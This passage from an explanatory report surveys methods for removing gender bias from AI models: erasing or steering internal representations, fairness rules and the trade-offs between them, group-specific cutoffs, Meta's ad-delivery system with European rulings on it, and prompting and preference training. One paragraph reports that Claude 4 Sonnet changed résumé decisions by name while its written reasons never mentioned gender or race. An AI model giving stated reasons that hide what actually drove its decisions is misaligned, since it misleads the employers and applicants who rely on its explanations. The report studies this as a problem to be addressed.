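| Repeating examples | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Deleting examples | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Deleting names and gendered words | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Deleting examples made the model behave much more fairly, but most of the effect was in the last layer. When the researchers left RoBERTa unchanged and trained only the last layer on the reduced data, the correlation fell to 0.15. The internal representation can't have become less biased, because it hadn't changed.

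Orgad and colleagues conclude that debiasing is less likely to last when gender is still easy to extract from a model's representations. The evidence for this is stronger on coreference than on biographies, where deleting names and gendered words hid gender best but barely improved the correlation used to measure bias, even before any retraining. On WinoBias, adding gender-swapped copies to the training data cut the gap between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences from 6.6 points to 2.3. The swapping seems to have changed the representation itself, because the gap rose only to 3.7 after they retrained the last layers on the original data, compared with 6.1 for a model that had never seen the copies.

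Gender information that remains in a model does no harm if a company uses the model as it is and the information never affects a decision. But companies often train an existing model further on their own data, and if those data are biased, the bias can easily return. Orgad and colleagues therefore advise people to inspect debiased models before reusing them, instead of rejecting debiasing methods, as Gonen and Goldberg came close to doing.

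### Editing a language model while it reads résumés

The early methods edited one vector per word or per text. A chatbot's language model computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token at every layer. Gender erased from one layer can therefore return at a later one. Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to each layer in turn, but they tried this only with grammatical categories such as "noun" and "verb".

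Karvonen and Marks (2025) tried a similar edit on hiring decisions in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They took about 110 real résumés from information technology, changed the names and pronouns to suggest a Black or white man or woman, and asked language models whether to interview each person. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, and most results are averages over the four.

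With a simple prompt, most models treated the groups almost equally. Then the researchers added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of women and Black candidates. Removing the passages about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

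The paper's main figures concern race, where the gaps were usually larger, and its appendix gives the results for gender. Adding Meta's details raised the average gap in women's favour from 1.1 to 4.9 points for Claude 4 Sonnet, from 0.7 to 2.6 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 3.8 to 6.1 for GPT-4o, which had not been neutral even with the simple prompt. The largest gender gap appeared when Gemini had to be selective and give a short reason for its answer, where it selected 49.6% of the women and 35.6% of the men for interview under the most detailed of the four instructions against bias.

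The models' explanations did not reveal this bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the name and pronouns changed, but it never mentioned race or gender in its written reasoning. In one pair, it accepted "Tamika Williams", citing her long technical experience, and rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, citing a lack of modern technical experience.

Karvonen and Marks then edited the activations of four models whose weights anyone can download. At each layer, they did the following for gender, and the same for race:

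1. Run the model on many short texts about men and women, and compute the average activations for each group, r₁ and r₂.
2. Subtract one average from the other, divide each number by its usual amount of variation, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the gender direction, u.
3. Find the midpoint between the two groups along that direction: b = ½(r₁·u + r₂·u).
4. While the model reads a résumé, move every activation v to the midpoint: new v = v − (v·u − b)u.

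If activations for men average 11 along the gender direction and those for women average 9, the method sets every activation to 10 along that direction. The older approach would set it to 0, far from the values the model normally computes. When the researchers tried the older approach, it badly damaged the two Gemma 3 models, which sometimes could no longer give a valid answer.

The edit is closely related to LEACE. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that removing a direction from a model's activations is a special case of LEACE when the activations average zero and the numbers in them are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Real activations don't meet these conditions, and Karvonen and Marks also rescale the numbers to find their direction. Their edit therefore generally won't make the averages for men and women exactly equal, so LEACE's guarantee doesn't apply and the edit has to be judged by its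 results.

The next table shows how many points higher the interview rate was for women than for men, averaged over the four instructions. A negative number means the rate was higher for men. The last column shows how many points each model lost on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | Meta: before | Meta: after | General Motors, selective: before | General Motors, selective: after | Loss on MMLU |
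|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 6.8 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.3 | −0.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.6 | 0.7 | 3.5 | −1.0 | 3.7 |

All the average gaps ended up below 2.5 points, for race as well as gender. The edit worked on real résumés with long prompts, which is encouraging because the researchers had found their directions in short invented texts about decisions such as hiring and lending. It also reduced racial gaps when only the name of a college hinted at race, which deleting applicants' names would not have done. By contrast, in a 2025 study by Nguyen and Tan that the researchers cite, erasing race from two smaller models roughly halved the bias but did not carry over well to differently worded prompts.

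However, the averages hide some failures, which matter because an employer would use one prompt, not the average of four. With one of the four instructions, the edit increased Gemma 3 12B's gap in favour of women from 3.6 to 5.4 points. With another, it turned a gap of 0.5 points in favour of women into one of 3.2 in favour of men. These errors partly cancel out in the average of 0.7. Each rate is based on about 220 decisions, so one changed decision shifts a gap by nearly half a point, and some of the variation is probably chance.

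The edit also changed how strict some models were. With Meta's details, Gemma 3 12B recommended interviews for 53.5% of all candidates before the edit and 67.0% after it. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't fully explain this one, because even Black candidates, whom the model had favoured most, had a rate of only about 59% before the edit. MMLU would not detect a change like this, so an employer would also have to check whether the edited model still picks good candidates.

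The method can be used without knowing in advance which sex a model favours. Where a model favours women in some jobs and men in others, as in the Bocconi study, moving everyone to the midpoint could in principle reduce both gaps. Karvonen and Marks tested only information technology jobs, so this remains to be shown.

The edit also requires access to the model's internal numbers, so the researchers could not test it on GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini. The companies that run these models could apply the edit themselves, but an employer that rents one can change only the prompt and how it uses the model's answers.

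## Can a model be held to a rule of equal treatment?

Another way to debias a model is to choose a rule for its decisions, such as selecting women and men at the same rate, and then adjust the model or its outputs until the decisions follow the rule. This can work even if the model's internal representation still reveals gender. Researchers can usually get a model close to satisfying one such rule. But the most common rules conflict, and the simplest way to enforce them in hiring is illegal in the United States.

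### Three rules and one set of applicants

Demographic parity means that a model selects women and men at the same rate. Equalized odds, or equal error rates, means that it accepts qualified women as often as qualified men, and unqualified women as often as unqualified men. Equal precision means that the women it selects turn out to be qualified as often as the men it selects.

Suppose that 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs, and that 500 of the men and 300 of the women are qualified. A screening model accepts 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified ones, whatever their sex.

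| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants accepted | 400 of 500 | 240 of 300 |
| Unqualified applicants accepted | 100 of 500 | 140 of 700 |
| Total selected | 500 | 380 |
| Share of those selected who are qualified | 80% | 63% |

The model has exactly equal error rates for women and men, but it breaks the other two rules. It selects women at 0.76 times the rate of men, and the women it selects are less often qualified than the men.

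Fixing either problem creates another. If the employer selects 500 women to match the men, at least 200 will be unqualified, because only 300 qualified women applied. Precision for women then can't exceed 60%, however good the model is. To reach 80% precision for women while accepting 240 qualified ones, the model could accept only 60 unqualified women. It would then accept 8.6% of unqualified women but 20% of unqualified men.

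The choice of rule depends largely on how far one trusts the records of who is qualified. Suppose 500 of the women were really qualified, but past raters overlooked 200 of them. If the model accepts those 200 at the same rate as everyone else recorded as unqualified, it accepts 40 of them. In total it accepts 280 of the 500 qualified women, or 56%, compared with 80% of the qualified men. An audit based on the same records would still find equal error rates.

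Demographic parity avoids this problem because it ignores qualifications. For the same reason, an employer could satisfy it by choosing the best men and picking the women at random.

### Why the rules conflict

The conflict doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved one version of it in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), and Alexandra Chouldechova proved another in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). Both papers discuss a dispute over racial bias in software that predicted whether American defendants would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that the software wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk more often than white ones. The company that made the software replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups.

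Chouldechova's result concerns yes-or-no decisions. If p is the share of a group that is qualified, then

share of unqualified accepted = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × share of qualified accepted

This follows from the definition of precision. For the men in the example, the formula gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, so the model accepts 20% of unqualified men. If precision and the share of qualified people accepted are the same for women, the last two factors stay the same. But p/(1 − p) is 0.43 for women, so the model has to accept only 8.6% of unqualified women. A model that accepts some qualified and some unqualified people can therefore have equal error rates and equal precision only if p is the same in both groups.

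Kleinberg and colleagues considered scores between 0 and 1. They asked for calibration, which means that 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 are qualified, among women and men alike. They also asked that qualified women and men have the same average score, x, and that unqualified women and men have the same average score, y. A short calculation shows why this is nearly impossible. With calibrated scores, a group's average score equals the share of it that is qualified:

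px + (1 − p)y = p, so y = p/(1 − p) × (1 − x)

y must equal 1 − x for the men and 0.43 × (1 − x) for the women. Both can be true only if x is 1 and y is 0, which means the model gives every qualified person the top score and every unqualified person the bottom one. The requirements are therefore compatible only if the model predicts perfectly or the groups have equal shares of qualified people.

One reply is that nobody needs exact equality, and that a model may come close enough to several rules at once. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that coming very close to all their conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal groups, but that leaves open how large a gap people will put up with. Changing the example shows what might be possible:

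| Qualified women, of 1,000 | Qualified and unqualified accepted | Precision: men | Precision: women | Women's selection rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 80% and 20% | 80% | 63% | 0.76 |
| 450 | 80% and 20% | 80% | 77% | 0.94 |
| 300 | 95% and 5% | 95% | 89% | 0.64 |

When the groups are similar, as in the second row, the model comes reasonably close to all three rules, and an employer could probably accept the remaining gaps. A more accurate model also makes it easier to combine equal error rates with equal precision. But accuracy doesn't help with demographic parity, and here it makes the disparity worse, since a perfect model would select 500 men and 300 women, a ratio of 0.6. So the reply works quite well for equal error rates and equal precision, but much less well for demographic parity when the groups really differ.

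### Training against an adversary

Adversarial debiasing imposes a rule of equal treatment during training. *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) trains two models together. The predictor learns a task, such as estimating a person's income bracket from census data. The adversary learns to predict the person's gender from the predictor's output.

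The adversary's inputs determine the rule. If it receives only the prediction, the predictor can keep it from inferring gender only by giving women and men the same spread of predictions, which amounts to demographic parity. If it also receives the correct answer, the prediction must reveal nothing about gender beyond what the correct answer does, which leads to equal error rates.

Call the predictor's error L_P and the adversary's error L_A. In the simplest version, the adversary tries to make L_A small while the predictor tries to make this small:

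L_P − αL_A

The number α sets how much accuracy the predictor should give up to confuse the adversary. Zhang and colleagues add a further term. At each step, they move the predictor's weights a little in the direction opposite to

∇L_P − proj(∇L_P) − α∇L_A

Here ∇ is the gradient, a list of how fast an error grows as each of the predictor's weights increases, and proj(∇L_P) is the part of the first gradient that lies along ∇L_A. Subtracting that part stops the predictor from becoming more accurate in ways that also help the adversary. The last term adjusts the weights to increase the adversary's error.

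For a predictor with two weights, suppose ∇L_P is (3, 4), ∇L_A is (1, 0) and α is 1. The expression is then (3, 4) − (3, 0) − (1, 0) = (−1, 4), so the first weight goes up and the second goes down by four times as much. Ordinary training would have lowered both. Lowering the first weight would have improved the predictions but also made gender easier to guess.

*Mitigating Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Adversarial Learning* (2022) adapts the technique to translation. It reports that the technique substantially reduced bias in the income task, but that how much bias it can remove is still an open question.

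Later results with adversarial training were mixed. *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2021) reports that adversarial methods for language remove only part of the bias and that training is often unstable. Even after a model is trained against several adversaries, a new classifier can usually still detect the attribute that training was meant to hide. Gonen and Goldberg found the same problem with word vectors. Han and colleagues got better and more stable results by forcing several adversaries to use different information from the model's internal representation.

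### A different cutoff for each group

In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nati Srebro leave the trained model alone and change how its scores become decisions. They choose a separate cutoff for each group. In this invented example, the model gives qualified women lower scores than qualified men:

| | Men, cutoff 70 | Women, cutoff 70 | Women, cutoff 65 |
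|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants accepted | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| Unqualified applicants accepted | 20% | 15% | 30% |

Lowering the women's cutoff to 65 gives qualified women the same chance of passing the screen as qualified men. Hardt and colleagues call this equal opportunity, and it may be all an employer wants. But the screen now accepts unqualified women more often than unqualified men, because its scores are less accurate for women and changing the cutoff can't make them more accurate.

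Equalising both kinds of error requires some randomness. The employer could use a lottery to reject 1 in every 30 men who passed and accept 2 in every 15 who failed. It would then accept 80% of qualified men and 30% of unqualified ones, the same as for women. This satisfies the rule by making worse decisions about men, and the employer would probably struggle to justify the lottery to a man who passed and was rejected.

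Separate cutoffs require little computation and no access to the model's internals, so they suit an employer that rents a model and can get scores from it. The employer also needs reliable records of who was qualified, and must know every applicant's gender when it decides. If the model's bias differs between jobs, as in the Bocconi study, each job needs its own pair of cutoffs.

### Correcting a whole batch of predictions

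Some biases are visible only across many predictions. If a model mistakes one male cook for a woman, that may be an ordinary error, but it's a bias if the model makes the same mistake with half of all male cooks. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, studied such errors in models that label pictures from imSitu and COCO, the collections that Wang and colleagues later tried to balance. They measured the bias of an activity by the share of men among the people doing it:

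b(cooking, man) = men cooking / (men cooking + women cooking)

In the training pictures from imSitu, 33% of the people cooking were men. In new pictures, the trained model labelled only 16% of the people cooking as men, an example of bias amplification. To measure amplification overall, Zhao and colleagues took the more common sex for each activity in the training data, subtracted its share there from its share in the predictions, and averaged the differences. For cooking, where women were more common, the difference is 0.84 − 0.67 = 0.17.

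Gender bias increased from the training data to the predictions by an average of 0.05 over 212 activities, and by more for activities that were already skewed toward one gender. The share of men fell from 40% to 12% for "serving" and rose from 88% to 100% for "tuning".

A model trained only for accuracy can amplify bias like this. If two-thirds of cooks are women and a picture doesn't show the cook clearly, "woman" is always the best guess. If the model guessed this way in half the pictures and got the other half right, the share of cooks it labeled as men would fall from 33% to about 16%. Guessing the majority would be enough to explain the figure, though it may not be what happened with cooking.

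The fix puts limits on the whole set of predictions. The share of men for each activity has to stay within 5 percentage points of its share in training, and among all the sets of labels that meet this condition, the method looks for the one with the highest total score. It gets there in small steps:

1. The model labels every picture in the batch.
2. A program works out the share of men for each activity and compares it with the training data.
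3. If an activity has too many women, the program lowers the score for "woman" in that activity by the same small amount in every picture.
4. The model labels the pictures again, and the cycle repeats up to 100 times.

The fix first changes predictions for the pictures the model was least certain about, which helps explain why it reduces accuracy so little. The table gives results on pictures that the researchers kept for the final test.

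| | Activities (imSitu): before | Activities (imSitu): after | Objects (COCO): before | Objects (COCO): after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels outside the 5-point limit | 149 | 102 | 38 | 16 |
| Average amplification | 0.042 | 0.025 | 0.040 | 0.021 |
| Accuracy score | 24.14 | 24.01 | 45.40 | 45.38 |

Bias amplification fell by 40.5% for activities and 47.5% for objects, with almost no loss in performance, but most of the activities that had been outside the limit remained outside it. The share of men among people labeled as cooking rose only from 16% to 20%, well short of the 28% that the limit required.

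The method's target is also modest. It tries to restore the ratio in the training data, so even if it had succeeded completely, the model would still have predicted twice as many women as men cooking. A hiring model treated this way would reproduce the employer's past ratio of women to men, unless someone chose another target. It would also have to process applicants in batches, and one person's result could depend on who else had applied. Wang and colleagues later found that even when the training data are balanced, a model's predictions can reveal more about gender than the labels in the data do.

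### Meta's ads

Meta, the owner of Facebook, has applied a rule of this kind to real ads. In 2022 it settled a lawsuit in which the US government alleged that its algorithms used characteristics such as sex and race to decide who saw housing ads. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* describes the Variance Reduction System, which Meta had to build so that the people who see a housing ad more closely match the people the advertiser wanted to reach.

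Those two groups can differ even if an advertiser doesn't target either sex. Meta (2023) acknowledges that people's interests and activity can affect how ads are distributed. The mechanism is an auction, which Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, describe with this formula:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

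The estimated action rate is how likely the user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. If Meta's models predict that women will ignore an ad for a mechanic's job, the ad loses more auctions to be shown to women, so fewer women see it.

The Variance Reduction System adjusts the bids. It compares two ratios for each ad, both based on impressions, the number of times that people see ads. The eligible ratio for women is their share of all the ad impressions that the targeted audience received in the past 30 days. The delivery ratio is their share of the impressions of this particular ad. The variance is half the sum of the differences for women and men:

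variance = ½ (|difference for men| + |difference for women|)

If the eligible ratio is 50% men and 50% women, and the ad's impressions go 40% to men and 60% to women, the variance is ½(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. A tenth of the impressions would have to move from women to men to match the eligible ratio. The system then raises or lowers bids to shift the ratio of impressions.

This is demographic parity for impressions, measured against how often people see ads in general. If women in the audience use Facebook more than men and receive 60% of all ad impressions, the system is designed to give them 60% of this ad's impressions, even if women make up only half the audience.

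The settlement required the variance for sex to be at most 10% for 91.7% of housing ads with 1,000 or more impressions, and at most 5% for 84.5% of them. For race, which Meta estimates from surnames and zip codes, the targets were 81% and 61%.

Guidehouse, a consultancy that Meta proposed and pays with the Justice Department's consent, checks compliance. Every four months Meta sends it figures for each housing ad, and Guidehouse recalculates the variance and compares the results with the targets. According to Imana and colleagues, Guidehouse doesn't run test ads and has little way to verify Meta's figures. The settlement also gave a federal court oversight until June 27, 2026, and the power to decide what information Meta must hand over.

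Even accurate figures could miss large disparities, because the targets count impressions rather than people. An ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times has a variance of zero. The targets also count every ad equally, however many people see it. The main target for race leaves out 19% of ads. Imana and colleagues used nearly 33,000 political ads as a stand-in and found that the largest 19% accounted for 79% of impressions. The loophole is smaller for sex, where the main target leaves out only 8.3% of ads, and there is no evidence that Meta has used it. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, adds that the system doesn't protect people against discrimination on a combination of grounds. For example, an ad could reach the right share of women and the right share of Black people, but hardly any Black women.

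Imana and colleagues also tested the system from outside. They ran 36 pairs of identical ads, for things like golf, a hair product and university courses, and declared one ad in each pair to be a housing ad, which turned the system on. In the 18 pairs that measured race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. In 15 of the 18 pairs that measured sex, the variance was below 5% even without the system, so the experiment shows little about how well the system corrects a large gender gap.

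The researchers didn't know Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them by averaging the results of the ads run with the system on, which makes the test partly circular. But very different ads reached similar audiences, as they should if the system works.

Ads with the system on reached 9.8% fewer people on average and cost 12% more per thousand people reached, partly because the system can cut impressions for one group without adding any for the other. Imana and colleagues also tried splitting an ad's budget, which reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's method. The rule itself therefore doesn't seem to require the lost reach or added expense of Meta's method.

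For job ads, the evidence is weaker still. In *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023), Meta said it would extend the system to American job and credit ads, which the settlement didn't require. With the system off, 60 to 65% of the hair product ad's impressions went to Black users. The share was 55 to 60% when Imana and colleagues declared it a job or credit ad, and 43 to 44% when they declared it a housing ad. So the voluntary version had little effect in this test, which covered only race and a single ad.

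### Rulings on job ads in Europe

On February 18, 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta had indirectly discriminated by gender when it showed job ads to Dutch Facebook users. The campaign group Global Witness had posted real job ads in several countries. According to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, their audience was 90.9% male for typically male jobs such as mechanic and 78.6% female for typically female ones such as preschool teacher.

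The complaint was about what Meta's own algorithm does after an advertiser places a job ad, so Meta's public position that it doesn't let advertisers target job ads by gender did not answer it. In *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*, the complainants' law firm, Prakken d'Oliveira, explains that the test was enough to establish a presumption of discrimination, which Meta failed to refute. The Institute held that Meta has a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and to neutralise any that it finds.

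France's Defender of Rights reached a similar conclusion on October 10, 2025. It found that the system treated users differently by gender and called this indirect discrimination. NDTV's *Meta Rejects French Rights Watchdog's Ruling Against Algorithm* reports that the Defender recommended that Meta make its job ads non-discriminatory and gave the company three months to report on its measures. Meta rejected the ruling.

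### When the fix is itself unequal treatment

A separate cutoff for women deliberately treats a man and a woman with the same score differently, which is close to what discrimination law exists to prevent. The law distinguishes direct discrimination, which is treating someone worse because of their sex, from indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral practice puts one sex at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. (American lawyers call these disparate treatment and disparate impact.) A fix for indirect discrimination can be direct discrimination against someone else.

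In American hiring, the text of the law settles much of this. Since 1991, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act has barred employers from adjusting employment test scores or using different cutoffs on the basis of sex. The text makes no exception for scores that were already biased. Guidelines adopted by US agencies in 1978 treated a selection ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of disparate impact, and the ratio in the example of the 1,000 men and 1,000 women is 0.76. The employer can't fix this by lowering the cutoff for women, but it can look for a better test to give everyone or try to show that the needs of the job justify the current one.

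The timing of a fix may also matter. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), a case about race, the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven for throwing out the results of a promotion exam after white firefighters had done much better than Black ones. But the Court also said that employers may consider, before they give a test, how to design it to be fair to everyone. By that logic, changing the training data or training against an adversary looks safer than adjusting the scores of people who have already applied. The Court wasn't considering machine learning, though, and adversarial training does require data on people's gender.

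The American government has also become less concerned with indirect discrimination. In April 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14281 told federal agencies to make disparate impact a low priority in enforcement. Workers can still sue over disparate impact under Title VII, which the order couldn't repeal. But an employer that leaves a model's bias uncorrected is now less likely to face federal enforcement, and may see more risk in a correction that uses gender.

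In the European Union, the main law on sex discrimination at work is Directive 2006/54/EC. Seminar slides by ERA (2026), a training academy for lawyers, highlight three of its articles. Article 2 defines direct and indirect discrimination, and Article 14 prohibits both in recruitment. Under Article 19, once a complainant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to show that there was none. This helps people who can test a model from outside but can't see how it works. Global Witness was in that position under similar Dutch rules.

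EU law also leaves some room for favouring the under-represented sex, within limits set by the Court of Justice. In *Marschall* (1997), the Court allowed a preference for women over equally qualified men, as long as the employer still considered each man's individual case. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a rule that gave a post to a less qualified candidate of the under-represented sex. A lower cutoff for women would probably fail under *Abrahamsson* if the scores measured merit fairly. But if the model scores women five points too low, a cutoff five points lower arguably selects equally qualified people, and the employer could defend it as a correction rather than a preference. The employer would need good evidence of the five-point error, and measures of bias often disagree.

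A Dutch case about race suggests that equality bodies may accept such corrections. *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) discusses Breeze, a dating app whose company suspected that its algorithm discriminated against dark-skinned users. In 2023 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights decided that Breeze was both allowed and required to prevent this. A dating app isn't an employer, and the Institute's decisions aren't binding, so the case is only weak evidence of how a court would treat a hiring model.

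Meta's system tries to avoid the problem by withholding users' gender from the part that adjusts the bids. That part receives the ad's latest variance and a numerical summary of the user, and learns which bids to raise to reduce the variance. The summary must contain some information about gender for this to work, so the system uses proxies to undo a bias that proxies helped to create. Neither the directive nor Title VII explicitly specifies whether that counts as treating people differently because of their sex.

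## Can a chatbot or image generator be told or trained to avoid bias?

An employer that rents a chatbot can instruct it to avoid bias, but can't change its training data or internal numbers. The company that built the model can also train it further on examples of good and bad answers. Either approach can greatly reduce the bias that a particular test measures. But stereotypes often return when the questions take a different form, and a fix that applies everywhere can overcorrect.

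### Telling the model not to discriminate

*Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) tested Claude 2.0, then a current model from the researchers' employer, Anthropic. The model answered yes or no to 70 kinds of decision, such as whether to make a job offer, approve a loan or grant parole, and "yes" was always good for the person concerned. Each question described the person in a paragraph, and the researchers varied only age, race and gender, which gave 9,450 questions.

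They converted the probability of a "yes", p, to log odds and compared each group with 60-year-old white men:

score = ln(p/(1 − p)) for the group − ln(p/(1 − p)) for the white men

Claude favoured women. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from OpenAI, puts women's advantage at about 0.3, enough to raise a 50% chance to 57%. A score of 0 means no difference, and a score of 1 would raise a 50% chance to 73%. The advantage was smaller when only a name indicated gender.

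Tamkin and colleagues then added short statements to the end of the questions. One told the model that "it is NOT legal to take into account ANY protected characteristics". Another also asked it to imagine that someone had removed those characteristics from the profile. Statements like these lowered the average score across seven traits, including being female, to about 0.15, and some other wordings brought the scores close to zero.

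A model could get a perfect score by saying yes to everyone, so the researchers compared its answers before and after adding the statements. The correlation was about 0.92, so the model still distinguished between cases much as before. But the cases were invented and had no right answers, so nobody could check whether its decisions were good.

Anti-bias instructions were less successful in more realistic tests. They left large gaps when Karvonen and Marks used detailed hiring prompts, and in the Bocconi study they either changed little or overcorrected. An instruction doesn't specify how large a model's bias is, or for which jobs it is reversed, so it's not surprising that the correction is often the wrong size.

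Promising a model a reward may reduce bias more than telling it to be fair. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had models make a series of hiring decisions, and the models formed new biases from their earlier experience. Telling them to be fair had little effect, but promising a bonus for diverse hiring made them far less biased. An employer that tried this with real applicants would have to choose the size of the bonus, and rewarding a model for picking women could itself be unequal treatment.

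### Searching for better wording

Instructions can also spoil answers that have nothing to do with gender. One earlier method starts every question with a sentence that contradicts a stereotype, such as "Despite being a male, Austin became a dental hygienist." When Xu, Fu and colleagues (*Auto-Search and Refinement*, 2025) combined this sentence with the question "What is a credit card?", the model began to define a credit card and then wrote about how unusual Austin's job was for a man.

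Their own system, FaIRMaker, writes a different instruction for each question. They built it in four steps:

1. **Search.** A program starts with a random string of tokens, s, and keeps changing it to make a small Llama 2 model more likely to give the better of two recorded answers to questions about gender. It tries to minimise

 −log P(better answer | s and question) + α log P(worse answer | s and question)

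 where α sets how much weight the worse answer gets.
2. **Filter.** Another model compares answers with and without each string, and the researchers keep the strings that helped.
3. **Translate.** The surviving strings are gibberish, so ChatGPT compares the answers they produced and writes readable instructions that might have had the same effect. It does this for about 9,000 questions about gender and 9,000 ordinary ones.
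4. **Train a writer.** A model with 3 billion parameters learns from these examples to write an instruction for any new question.

When someone asks the chatbot a question, the small model writes an instruction in about a second and a half, and the chatbot receives both the question and the instruction. The method needs no access to the chatbot's internal numbers, so it also works with closed models.

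The table gives bias scores on the gender questions in BBQ, where 0 means no lean towards stereotypes. The fixed instruction is a plain request for fairness that stays the same for every question.

| Model | Answer in the text: original | Answer in the text: FaIRMaker | Answer in the text: fixed instruction | Ambiguous: original | Ambiguous: FaIRMaker | Ambiguous: fixed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
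| Llama 2 (Alpaca) | 1.07 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 2.23 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 1.67 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Qwen 2 | 4.64 | 2.93 | 5.04 | 1.38 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.21 | 0.69 | 1.75 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Xu and colleagues report that FaIRMaker at least halved the bias in every model, but this is true only of the ambiguous questions. When the text contained the answer, FaIRMaker reduced bias by only 37% for Qwen 2 and 43% for Qwen 2.5. Its clearest advantage is that it never made the bias worse, whereas the fixed instruction did for both Qwen models. On ambiguous questions, the fixed instruction did nearly as well for most models.

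The evidence for closed models is thin. The researchers tested only one, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and couldn't calculate its BBQ scores because they had no access to its probabilities, so they used GPT-4 to rate its answers to questions about gender. The average rating was 4.72 without any instruction, 4.87 with the fixed instruction and 4.88 with FaIRMaker, so FaIRMaker's extra complexity brought almost no improvement over the fixed instruction on this model.

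### Training on preferred answers

Companies train chatbots partly on preference data, which consist of questions with two answers each, one marked as better. If the better answer is also less biased, this training can reduce bias. But the data can contain bias too. *GenderAlign* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) examined a widely used public collection and found gender bias in 293 of the 3,154 preferred answers meant to counter it.

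They therefore made a collection of about 8,000 pairs about gender. They started from sexist sentences in two existing datasets and passages from five books on subjects such as women in science. GPT-3.5 turned each into a question and an unbiased answer, which became the preferred answer. The rejected answer came from a Llama 2 model trained to follow instructions but not to avoid harmful answers. For example, such a model might respond to a claim that it's normal for women to do the cooking by saying that this is their traditional role.

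The training method was direct preference optimisation. For each pair, it adjusts the model to reduce

loss = −log σ(β[log(P(preferred)/P₀(preferred)) − log(P(rejected)/P₀(rejected))])

Here P is the probability that the model now gives an answer, P₀ is the probability before this training, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. β controls how far the model moves from its starting point, and Zhang and colleagues set it to 0.1. At the start of training, the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training makes the preferred answer ten times as likely and the rejected one a tenth as likely, the bracket rises to about 4.6 and the loss falls to 0.49.

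Human judges then ranked answers from three versions of a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, giving 3 points to the least biased and 1 to the most. The untreated version averaged 1.58, the version trained on the older public collection 1.91, and the GenderAlign version 2.51. On BBQ, the bias score fell from 3.0 to 0.4 when the text contained the answer and from 2.2 to 0.3 when it didn't. A model with 13 billion parameters improved less, from 4.1 to 2.8 in the first case and from 2.5 to 1.7 in the second.

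These results are weaker than they look. The judges' questions came from the same collection as the training data. Only about half the rejected answers were biased, while the rest were just worse, so the model partly learned to write more like GPT-3.5. The smaller model got 27.9% of the BBQ questions right before training and 30.7% after, when guessing among three options would get about 33%, so its low bias score is weak evidence of fairness.

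Results on newer models are mixed. Lan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Acmite*, trained several small models on GenderAlign:

| | Phi-4-mini: before | Phi-4-mini: after | Qwen3 4B: before | Qwen3 4B: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ bias, ambiguous (ideal 0) | −1.59 | −0.49 | 0.14 | 1.87 |
| BBQ bias, answer in the text (ideal 0) | 1.18 | 0.77 | −1.62 | 2.68 |
| BBQ accuracy, answer in the text | 89.4% | 62.1% | 86.6% | 85.1% |
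| StereoSet stereotype score (ideal 50) | 67.5 | 67.0 | 67.5 | 67.0 |

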